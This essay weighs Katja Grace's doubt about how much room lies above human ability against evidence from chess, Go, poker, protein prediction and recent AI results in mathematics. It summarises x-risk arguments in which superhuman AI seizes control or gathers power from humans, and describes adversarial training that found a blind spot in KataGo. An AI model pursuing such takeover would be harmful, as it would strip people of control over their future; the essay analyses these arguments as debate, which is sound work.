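# Is there much room for AI above human ability? Katja Grace's doubt and the evidence from games and science

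## What did Katja Grace say about room above human ability, and how was she answered?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance, called the ceiling. Logic, physics, limits on computation or missing information may set the ceiling. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, since a careful child can learn to play it perfectly. Arithmetic had an enormous amount, as calculators showed. Headroom matters to AI safety because the best-known arguments for alarm depend on machines becoming vastly better than people at planning, science, persuasion and similar tasks, which can happen only if people are now well short of the ceiling at those tasks.

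Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a project on the future of AI, pressed this point in a blog post, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). The post lists the gaps she saw in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She reconstructs the argument in three steps. First, superhuman AI systems, if people build them, will probably be goal-directed, since goal-directed systems are economically useful and training may produce them even when nobody intends it. Second, their goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, because nobody knows how to give a powerful system the right goals, and most wrong goals would give it a reason to seize control of everything. Third, a future with such systems will probably be bad, because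 they could take control from humans, either quickly or by slowly gathering power and resources.

Doubt about headroom is the fourth of her objections to the last step, the claim that such systems could overpower humanity. The first three are that human power comes more from society's shared knowledge than from individual intelligence, that people with good tools may perform nearly as well as AI agents, and that employers have reason to distrust systems whose values they cannot check.

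Grace says that how much room there is above human ability is, to her knowledge, an open question. She adds, "My guess is a lot, but it isn't obvious." She objects that the argument for doom needs a premise about this headroom, and she had not seen anyone support it. In a podcast interview the following year, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she said that none of her counterarguments was a knockdown, and that her last rough calculation had given about a 19% chance of the world's destruction.

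Her comparison also includes "technologically aided humans", meaning people working with the best available tools, including AI that is not itself an agent. Suppose that on some measure the ceiling is c, the best unaided human performance is h and the best aided performance is a. The headroom above unaided people is c − h, but the most that an AI agent could gain over aided people is c − a, which is smaller and shrinks whenever the tools improve. An agent that made art, in Grace's example, would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use image generators. Unless the tools are restricted, no AI could count as better than aided humans, because, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, people could always match a superintelligence by first building one and then using it. They therefore define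 a superintelligence as a system that can at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

### Where Grace expects little room, and where much

At some tasks, people know what the best performance looks like and get close to it. Besides tic-tac-toe, Grace mentions solving Rubik's cubes reliably and extracting calories from fuel. The room for improvement depends a good deal on the measure. A machine cannot solve the cube much more reliably than an expert, but it can solve it much faster.

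Forks are an example of a larger class of tasks in which people have already captured most of the value. Most of a fork's value comes from having a handle with prongs on the end. A machine might think of improvements more than twice as fast as human designers, but if forks are already 95% as good as they can be, as Grace supposes, a perfect fork would be worth only about 5% more than a current one.

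In her remaining examples, there is little headroom because the tasks are so hard that further gains soon become intractable. For problems in certain complexity classes (groups defined by how much computation a solution takes), there are limits to how well any method can do across the board. In chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so each extra day of forecast requires starting data that is more accurate by some constant factor, and better reasoning cannot make up for data that nobody has. Grace thinks that AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than humans can. These hard tasks are the most interesting part of her list, because politics and war look much more like weather than like tic-tac-toe.

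Grace thinks other tasks may leave more room above human ability. These include tasks where thinking time sets the pace and doing the job twice as fast is twice as good, and tasks whose optimum may be radically better than anything yet seen. In chess, for example, theory might show how high Elo ratings (numbers for playing strength, from which one can compute the expected score between two players) would have to climb before play became perfect. She writes that the figure may be very high, but she does not know it. She also includes work that people do by plainly inefficient methods. Before calculators existed, one could perhaps have predicted that they would beat people at sums, because people hold only a few digits in their heads and holding digits is not intrinsically hard. Grace suspects that her own thinking about macroeconomics is similarly inefficient, since she seems to borrow her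 intuitions about water for it.

Contests come first on Grace's own list of tasks with much headroom. The value of a given level of skill in a contest depends on the opponent's level, so extra skill keeps helping for as long as the opponent keeps competing. But in a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the total available to win never grows. Grace therefore separates two senses of doing much better than humans. An AI may well beat the humans, but it cannot get more out of the situation than they ever did, and if all sides invest in better play, nobody ends up better off.

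That is right, but if the worry is takeover, beating the opponent is what counts. People could lose control of the future even if the winner created no new value. Grace also slightly overstates how much room above human ability contests have in general. Rivalry keeps it valuable to be better than one's opponent, but only the depth of the game determines how much better anyone can be, and tic-tac-toe, which is also a zero-sum contest, leaves no room at all.

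Grace also describes what the world would look like if headroom were scarce, which makes her objection easier to check than most. In that world, many of today's challenges would stay hard for AI. Nobody could predict or manipulate human behaviour very far beyond what people have already explored, and plans could become only slightly more complicated than today's before uncertainty overwhelmed them. Much better advertisements would soon meet much better resistance, and superb virtual prosecutors would face superb virtual defence attorneys, leaving things as they were. Companies would go through a few rounds of new attacks and defences, then settle into another equilibrium. Better commercial decisions would add some value to products that already delivered much of what they could. Social conflicts would remain mostly intractable. Science would have "a brief golden age" until researchers had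 made the easy discoveries that AI brought within reach, and it would move extremely fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck, which in her view excludes medicine.

Part of this argument doesn't depend on a ceiling on ability. The lawyers and the advertisers end up where they began because both sides have AI, and their skill might by then be far above any human's. The claims about predicting behaviour, planning under uncertainty and science running out of easy discoveries do depend on how much room there is above human ability.

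### The replies to her post

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that the case for AI risk requires room above human ability only at some economically valuable tasks, so that companies have a reason to build very powerful systems, and at taking over the world. They find it very clear that there is room in both areas, guess that most of their readers will agree, and do not argue the point further.

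The logical point is correct, and it rules out any inference from forks to safety. But Grace had called headroom at takeover an open question, and her critics assert it without argument. They also describe it as AI being better at taking over the world than people are at defending it, which compares two sides rather than measuring the room above human ability. An attacker might win with very little headroom if attacking is easy, or fail with a lot of it if the defenders also have AI.

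Grace expects rival systems to cancel one another out, but Jenner and Treutlein reply that they expect the rivalry to raise the danger. Once one party uses a powerful AI to place its election advertisements, the other party needs a system that can beat it, which is a harder objective. For this and other reasons, they expect people to keep building stronger systems until one is strong enough to disempower humanity. This escalation can continue only while there is room for stronger systems, so their argument depends more on room above human ability than the version Grace attacked, in which the systems were only somewhat better than the best human.

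Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that regards superhuman AI as an extinction threat, answered on Twitter that ribosomes show that "cognition-bound superpowers exist". A ribosome is the molecular machine in living cells that reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins to order. Since ribosomes exist, physics allows programmable factories on the scale of molecules. Human engineers cannot yet design anything to rival them, so people are far below what is possible in at least one field that would confer great power. This argument is stronger than the other short replies because it points to an actual object. But it doesn't show that thought alone could get there. Evolution arrived at the ribosome by trial and error over an immense stretch of time, so the claim that such powers are "cognition-bound" still needs defending.

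Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, developed the idea more fully in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that biology already contains "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood", and that any intelligence that understood biochemistry at the deepest level could build such factories for its own purposes. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI, answers that it is probably not that simple. It cites the book's own early chapters, which argue that AI models are too complex for anyone to design them to follow instructions predictably. The reviewer agrees, and thinks the lesson applies more widely than Soares and Yudkowsky acknowledge, presumably to other complex systems that a clever designer might hope to master.

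One commenter thought Grace's objection "adjacent to the lump-of-labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine does leaves less for people. The commenter did not develop the comparison, but the idea is perhaps that Grace looks for room for improvement only within existing tasks, whereas more capable minds would add new ones. This works well against the example of forks, because someone who cannot improve the fork can invent something else that people want. It does not answer the point about the limits of forecasting, because inventing new tasks does not change those limits.

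Another reader, who went through her objections one by one, appealed to speed and to nanotechnology. A general superintelligence would reason as well as people and much faster, and progress would hardly wait for brains that think a hundred times more slowly. Grace already counts tasks paced by thinking among those with much headroom, so the dispute is really over how much of the work that matters is like that. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster while everything else stays the same, the project as a whole becomes

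1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With s at 100, a project that is half thinking goes about twice as fast, one that is 90% thinking about nine times, and one that is 99% thinking about fifty times. A hundredfold advantage in thought can therefore come down to a mere doubling in a field full of slow experiments, which is roughly what Grace expects of medicine. As for nanotechnology, the same reader calls mastery of it a bare minimum for a superintelligence and cites Soares on ribosomes, which adds no evidence to his.

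None of these replies uses evidence from games, although chess and Go are the usual examples when people argue that machines can go far beyond humans.

### The argument from games

The clearest statement of that argument is elsewhere, in MIRI's own *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to AI as an extinction threat. *The Problem* begins with the thesis that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities. It notes that when people have found a way to automate a computational task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better, faster and at greater scale. In board games and in predicting the structure of proteins, AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before it vastly surpassed them. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had no human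 games to study, went in three days from knowing nothing about Go to playing far better than any person.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, had made a similar argument from Go alone. He argued that AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, disproved the expectation that a program would struggle after reaching the human level because it had no better players to learn from. He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "will not be upper-bounded by human ability", though he grants that theoretical bounds exist and thinks them very high. He uses AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in the same way. Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and he notes that this objection is less common now.

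Set out in premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. In board games and protein structure prediction, machines went far past the best people soon after drawing level with them.
2. At those tasks, therefore, the best human performance had been far below the ceiling.
3. People are no nearer to the ceiling at science, strategy and the other tasks that bring power.
4. AI will come to do those tasks at least as well as people do.
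5. Therefore AI will go far past people at those tasks too.

Yudkowsky draws his conclusion more or less directly from the game, while MIRI supports its own with facts about brains and computers. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and computers can hold far more in working memory. Evolution did not shape the brain for science, and the width of the human birth canal restricted its size. MIRI concludes that these facts make it much less likely that AI will get stuck for long at about the level of the best human scientists, which is a more cautious claim than the premises alone suggest.

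The history behind the opening premise was more gradual than the premise suggests. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace estimates that AI took about thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman play, ending in 2017. The Slate Star Codex blogger, who found her evidence convincing overall, remarks that computers took decades to get from mediocre human performance to genius in field after field. MIRI is speaking only of the stretch at the very top, so both accounts can be true. A slow climb also doesn't count against room above human ability, since a program that needs thirty years to catch the best players may still be able to improve far beyond them.

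The argument depends mostly on the step from games to everything else. Genewein and colleagues reach a conclusion like MIRI's without taking that step. They think it unlikely that AI will plateau near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together, because digital minds gain speed, memory, copies of themselves and shared experience as computing power grows. Their definitions use AlphaGo and AlphaFold only as examples of systems that fall short of superintelligence because they are superhuman in single domains, and describe superintelligence itself as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". But more speed and memory improve performance only at some tasks, and Grace was asking which ones. Kaj Sotala had considered the difficult case of prediction in an earlier paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, using research on how human experts simulate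 events and recognise patterns. He accepts that the limits to prediction are very real, but concludes that in practice they do little to limit what AI could do.

The usual reply is that games are unlike the rest of life, an objection Yudkowsky anticipated in 2017 in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. He was arguing mainly about speed, against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. That is good evidence that, in Go at least, methods refined by generations of experts were still far from the best possible. Yudkowsky concedes, however, that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing against itself. He suggests that Hanson's side might now fall back on the claim that the wider world contains many facts that are very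 hard to learn, even for a mind that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days. He clearly thinks this a desperate position and asks his readers to watch for evidence against it. Five years later, Grace made a similar claim about medicine, where she expects the main bottleneck to remain even with faster thinking.

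## How far above the best people do machines play games?

Chess has the best-developed scale for measuring the gap. If a player's Elo rating is D points below the opponent's, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford gives Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 as the highest human rating and puts the best engines (chess-playing programs) above 3600. For a rating difference (D) of 718, the formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.016 per game, so in a hundred games he could expect roughly three draws and ninety-seven losses. The engine's lead over Carlsen is about two-thirds of Carlsen's lead over a strong club player rated 1800.

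This figure is an extrapolation, because people and engines earn their ratings in separate pools of players, with very few games between the two. Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, rates Stockfish 19, the latest release of the leading engine, at 3905, but calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engine ratings have had no human equivalent since engines surpassed people. Even among engines, ratings depend on the pool. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one chess variant and 3829 in another. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so the numbers on separate lists have no common reference point.

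### How far is chess from perfect play?

Grace left open what rating perfect chess would have. Nobody knows, though several people have tried to estimate it. The most careful attempt is in computer scientist Ken Regan's seminar notes for the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). Regan calls a way of playing "top-class" if it can expect to score at least a quarter of a point per game against every possible opponent, including a perfect one. He thinks it plausible that the best engines already qualify, given plenty of time and a little randomness to stop opponents from preparing traps. By the Elo formula, a score of 0.25 corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be more than about 200 points above it. Regan suggests 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play, but warns that he cannot distinguish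 levels of skill above about 3100 with his data.

The argument depends on draws, because an engine that never beat a perfect player could still score a quarter of a point per game by drawing half the time. Strong engines are very hard to beat. In results from 2018, 839 of the 1,000 games between DeepMind's AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 were draws. Testers now start engine games from lopsided openings to reduce draws, but 63.4% of Stockfish 19's 39,000 games in Pohl's tests were still draws.

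Stronger players tend to draw more with each other, so some people estimate the rating of perfect play by extending this trend until every game is a draw. A contributor to the forum discussion *Perfect play* got about 4400 this way, and a similar calculation using both human and engine games gives about 5200. Another contributor found such low figures funny and guessed that perfect play was 2,000 to 3,000 points above the engines.

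Frequent draws are weaker evidence of near-perfect play than they seem. A post in another forum discussion, *The rating of a perfect player*, points out that people rated about 2700 already draw with one another often, although the top engines take nearly every point from them. Frequent draws show that two players are well matched in a game where small errors often don't lose, and both may still be far from perfect. A perfect player's rating would also depend on how it chose among moves that are equally good in theory. If a position is a theoretical draw, many moves may preserve the draw, and a player who chose among them at random would never lose but might seldom beat a weak opponent. To earn a very high rating, a perfect player would also have to know which moves people find hard to answer.

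Considering luck gives a much looser limit. Suppose every position offers three sensible moves, one of them perfect, and a player makes 40 moves in a game. Someone who chose among the three at random would play a perfect game once in 3^40 attempts, and so would score at least ½ × 3^−40 per game against a perfect opponent, which is a gap of about 7,750 points. Carlsen is surely better than such a player, so on these assumptions perfect play is below about 10,600.

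Engines are still improving. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18. In Pohl's tests, the newest development version is 74 points above Stockfish 17. That would use up more than a third of the room that Regan allows, although lopsided openings probably exaggerate the difference. How much room engines have left is therefore uncertain, but even the bottom of Regan's range is more than 600 points above Carlsen.

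### What the best players need for an even game

Odds games avoid the problem of separate rating pools, because people play the machine directly and the size of the handicap measures the gap. Volunteers have trained versions of the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero to play people from positions it should lose. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that one version, starting without one of its knights, won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each side had 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds per move. With the same handicap against another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, Leela won 6 games, drew 7 and lost 1, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

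At blitz, with about three minutes a side, the world's best players struggle even when given much larger advantages. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9½–4½ with an extra rook. In 2026 Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, offered a prize to the first titled player to beat a version that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) names only one player who did, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, who won 20–14 overall after losing on the first day.

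People do better against machines in slower games. In November 2025, players in Jerusalem played Leela with 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, and in 31 of the games Leela started without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of those games, drew 8 and lost 5, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Every player who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish. From these games, Kaufman estimates that at slow speeds a rook handicap makes an even match for a player rated about 2400, and a knight handicap for one rated about 2600. Carlsen is rated well above 2600, so on that estimate he would beat Leela in a slow match with a knight's start, and would need less than a knight for an even match. Nakamura, by comparison, needs more than a rook at blitz.

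These results are better evidence of how much people err than of how well chess can be played. After giving up a rook, a player who cared only about the theoretical result would see every move as losing and have no reason to prefer any of them. Leela wins by making positions so complicated that people eventually miss something, and theoretically perfect play does not include that skill.

Go players even up a game by letting the weaker player put extra stones on the board at the start. Before AlphaGo, programs could beat professionals of the top rank, 9 dan, only with four or five extra stones, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 without extra stones. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017.

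AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Winning every game gives only a lower limit on the gap in strength. If the older program's chance of winning each game had been above about 3%, it would probably have won at least one, and a 3% chance corresponds to a gap of roughly 600 Elo points. DeepMind's own ratings put the gap at more than 1,400. But both players were machines, so the match is only indirect evidence about people.

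Better evidence came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against the open-source program KataGo. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, so Shin received two stones and more time to give both sides a roughly equal chance. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, values the two stones at about 17 points of territory. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly, won the second by 4½ points and won the third by 11½, according to now 財經's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits the two stones, but Shin did not win on even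 terms.

According to Go lore, professionals before 2016 usually thought they would need three handicap stones against a perfect opponent, the "god of Go", or perhaps four if their lives depended on it. A two-stone match against a program on a short clock is consistent with that estimate. The professionals seem to have had a fair idea of how far they were from perfect play, and the surprise was how soon a machine covered so much of that distance.

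People have also come closer to the best possible play by learning from machines. Stafford describes research on 125 years of professional chess, which found a steady rise in the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice. The share rose faster among players born after about 1980, who could train with strong programs when young. Shin has also learned a great deal from AI, so the gap in 2026 would have been wider if he had trained only with people.

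### Games with small or uncertain margins

In draughts (checkers), the best human player had almost no room to improve. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the dominant champion of the twentieth century, lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995, two of them to the team's program, Chinook. No machine could have beaten Tinsley by much, because a player who makes no mistakes can always draw. Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, so a very good player can come close to perfect play even when a game has far more positions than anyone could examine.

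Poker is harder to judge because luck obscures differences in skill. In 2015 another Alberta program, Cepheus, essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. Its strategy is so close to perfect that someone could play against it for a lifetime without showing, with ordinary statistical confidence, that they had an edge. Results in this game swing by about five big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player with an advantage of a twentieth of a big blind per hand would need roughly 27,000 hands to demonstrate it, so short matches against professionals are weak evidence of who is better.

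Machines took a little longer to beat professionals at poker without fixed bet sizes. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a survey of how machines compare with people, describes a statistical tie in 2015 between professionals and the program Claudico. Its successor Libratus won decisively in 2017, by about 15 blinds per hundred hands over 120,000 hands. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, by a smaller margin. Winnings per hand cannot be compared with Elo points, and we cannot tell from a clear win at poker how much better anyone could play.

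In StarCraft II, a video game of war and economic management, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server in 2019. The developers limited its speed because fast, precise clicking could otherwise have won games without good strategy. An earlier version had beaten two professionals 5–0 each while seeing more of the map at once than a person can, but a version with a human-like view lost its game. DeepMind did not stage a formal match against the world's best players under the final rules, so AlphaStar's margin over them remains uncertain.

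Meta's program Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. Over 40 online games in 2022, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of people who had played more than once. That does not show that it plays better than the best people. Researchers who later studied its games with people found that it won mainly through better moves, and that people were still better at persuasion.

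Machines took longer to surpass people at Stratego, in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three on an online platform in 2022 but had no clear lead over the best players. A program called Ataraxos established a clear lead in 2025 by soundly beating the game's most decorated player, after training that cost only a few thousand dollars. Before then, anyone who estimated the room above human ability in Stratego from how well machines played would have put it much too low.

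### Strong programs with blind spots

A program can be far better than every professional in ordinary games and still lose badly to someone who knows its weaknesses. Choi reports in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* that the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023. Researchers had trained a second program to search for positions that KataGo misjudged. The search showed that KataGo often treated large, ring-shaped groups of stones as safe when they were in danger. Pelrine learned to build such positions himself and played without a computer's help.

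KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. Other researchers then tested three defences: training on hand-made examples, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but in results from 2024 none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which used variations on the same ring.

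Perfect chess could be further above today's engines than the 200 points Regan estimated if Stockfish has a weakness like the one Pelrine exploited in KataGo. KataGo scored one point in 15 games against Pelrine, about 0.07 per game, so it could not have been top-class at Go in Regan's sense, although it would have beaten him easily in ordinary play. Nobody has found such a weakness in Stockfish.

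### How quickly did machines pass people?

MIRI's *The Problem* claims that AI vastly outstrips every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Critics who share much of MIRI's concern about AI replied that this was false of chess and Go. Chess programs could play at a human level by the mid-1960s, then took about forty years to become clearly superhuman. Go programs took about eight years to get from competent play in 2009 to AlphaGo Zero, while Grace's estimate of thirty years counts from beginner-level play. The survey of AI performance finds a similar delay in limit poker, where 18 years passed between better-than-average play and Cepheus.

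The disagreement is partly about what it means to do a task "at all". If playing Go means beating one of the thousand best professionals, MIRI is nearly right, since AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating Ke Jie in 19 months. A defender of the document conceded that the wording was hyperbolic and suggested saying instead that people can usually no longer compete within a handful of years after machines become competitive with professionals. The critics thought that even this change would matter a good deal, because several years with AI at about human level would give people time to study such systems and use them for safety research. This dispute is about how fast machines pass people and doesn't address how far above them machines end up.

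Centuries of study by talented people who devoted their lives to chess and Go did not bring them close to the best possible play. This is the most important evidence from games about headroom, because it shows that the leading experts in an old field can be far from its ceiling. Draughts shows, however, that a complicated game does not always leave much room above the best human. Even within a single game, the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. A head start of 17 points, less than 5% of the 361 points on a Go board, made Shin's match with KataGo roughly even. Without it, KataGo would have won almost every game.

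## How much has AI exceeded human researchers in science and mathematics?

Science has no ratings like those in chess, so we have to judge AI's lead by the problems it has solved and how well people had done on them. MIRI and Yudkowsky both cite the prediction of protein structures, the best-known case before 2026.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2020 researchers had found the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins this way, but they knew the amino-acid sequences of billions. They had been trying for about fifty years to predict the shape from the sequence alone.

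Since 1994 they have tested their methods in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which takes place every two years. The organisers hand out sequences whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. To score a prediction, they lay it over the experimental structure and count the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score, known as GDT for "global distance test", is the average of the four percentages:

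GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all targets and 87 in the hardest category, where the best median two years earlier had been below 60. Jumper and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

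AlphaFold 2 beat other computational methods, not people folding proteins by hand. Experts adjusted the results of some of those methods, so its rivals were close to what Grace calls technologically aided humans. It also beat laboratories on time and cost, but it could not beat them on accuracy, because the contest judges predictions against experimental structures. Those structures have errors too. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) found that two crystal structures of the same protein typically differ by about 0.6 ångströms, while AlphaFold's predictions differ from experiment by about 1.0. The older methods had left a lot of room for improvement, and AlphaFold 2 achieved most of that improvement at once.

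DeepMind did not enter the next contest, in 2022, but most of the leading teams built on AlphaFold 2. They made their largest gains on complexes of several proteins. Teams that relied on human expertise still did better than deep learning teams on RNA, for which far fewer structures are known. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and DNA, but RNA and antibodies remained difficult in that year's contest.

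A protein's structure shows where a drug might attach, but not whether the drug will reach the right tissue, whether it will poison the liver, or whether blocking the protein will help the patient. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail, mostly for reasons like these.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

The comparison with people is much more direct in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that many of the best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. In September 2026 OpenAI settled a question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, each worth a million dollars, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372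 major open problems, and later that month it proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was solved in November. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis places all the zeros, apart from some trivial exceptions, on a single line. If they do lie there, the number of primes below x never differs from a known smooth formula by much more than √x.

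Progress towards the Riemann hypothesis can be roughly measured by the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove are on the critical line. Brian Conrey raised it to 40% in 1989, and other people added less than two percentage points over the next three decades. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had failed to prove the whole hypothesis but had raised the share from 41.6% to 67.2% while trying. This suggests that the slow progress before then did not mean the subject was near its limit.

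On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

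Alpöge contributed a good deal to the proof. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he steered the work towards a combination of two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof therefore shows how far an aided human can go beyond unaided ones, and is weaker evidence about how much further an AI agent could go.

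Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who wrote ten pages every day would need 68 years to write that much. Nobody fully understands the proof yet. But Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, so its present length may reflect how Claude found it more than how hard the theorem is.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis involved much less human help. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any assignment meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. Decades of work had brought this down to about 1.31ⁿ, which is still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time, at least 2^(cn) steps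 for some constant c above zero. Computer scientists went on to prove many other problems hard on the assumption that this was true.

It was false. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs a number of steps that grows roughly as

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

The factor that multiplies n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed c. Anthropic (2026) published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens (word fragments), or something like ten million words. Within days of the announcements, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. Specialists who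 knew the problem well had therefore spent 27 years missing an argument that people could follow and simplify in a few days.

The games suggested, and these cases establish, that able people can fail at a problem for decades, or even a century and a half, without being near the ceiling on ability. They may have been looking in the wrong places, or the proof may have needed more patience and a wider knowledge of the literature than one career allows.

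They also show how much the measure matters. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm still tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the methods that practical 3-SAT programs already use, so the enormous theoretical improvement would not make software such as schedulers any faster.

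Grace had listed computational limits among her reasons to expect little headroom, and the refutation is a reason to be cautious about that argument, since the limits people cite are often conjectures. Some of them do hold, however. The October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. One consequence concerns splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Given the conjecture, no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Almost nobody expects that, though the question is still open. So people had reached the limit for this task some thirty years before an AI proved it was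 the limit. The limit applies only to guarantees that cover every possible network, and a cleverer program may still do better on the networks that people actually have.

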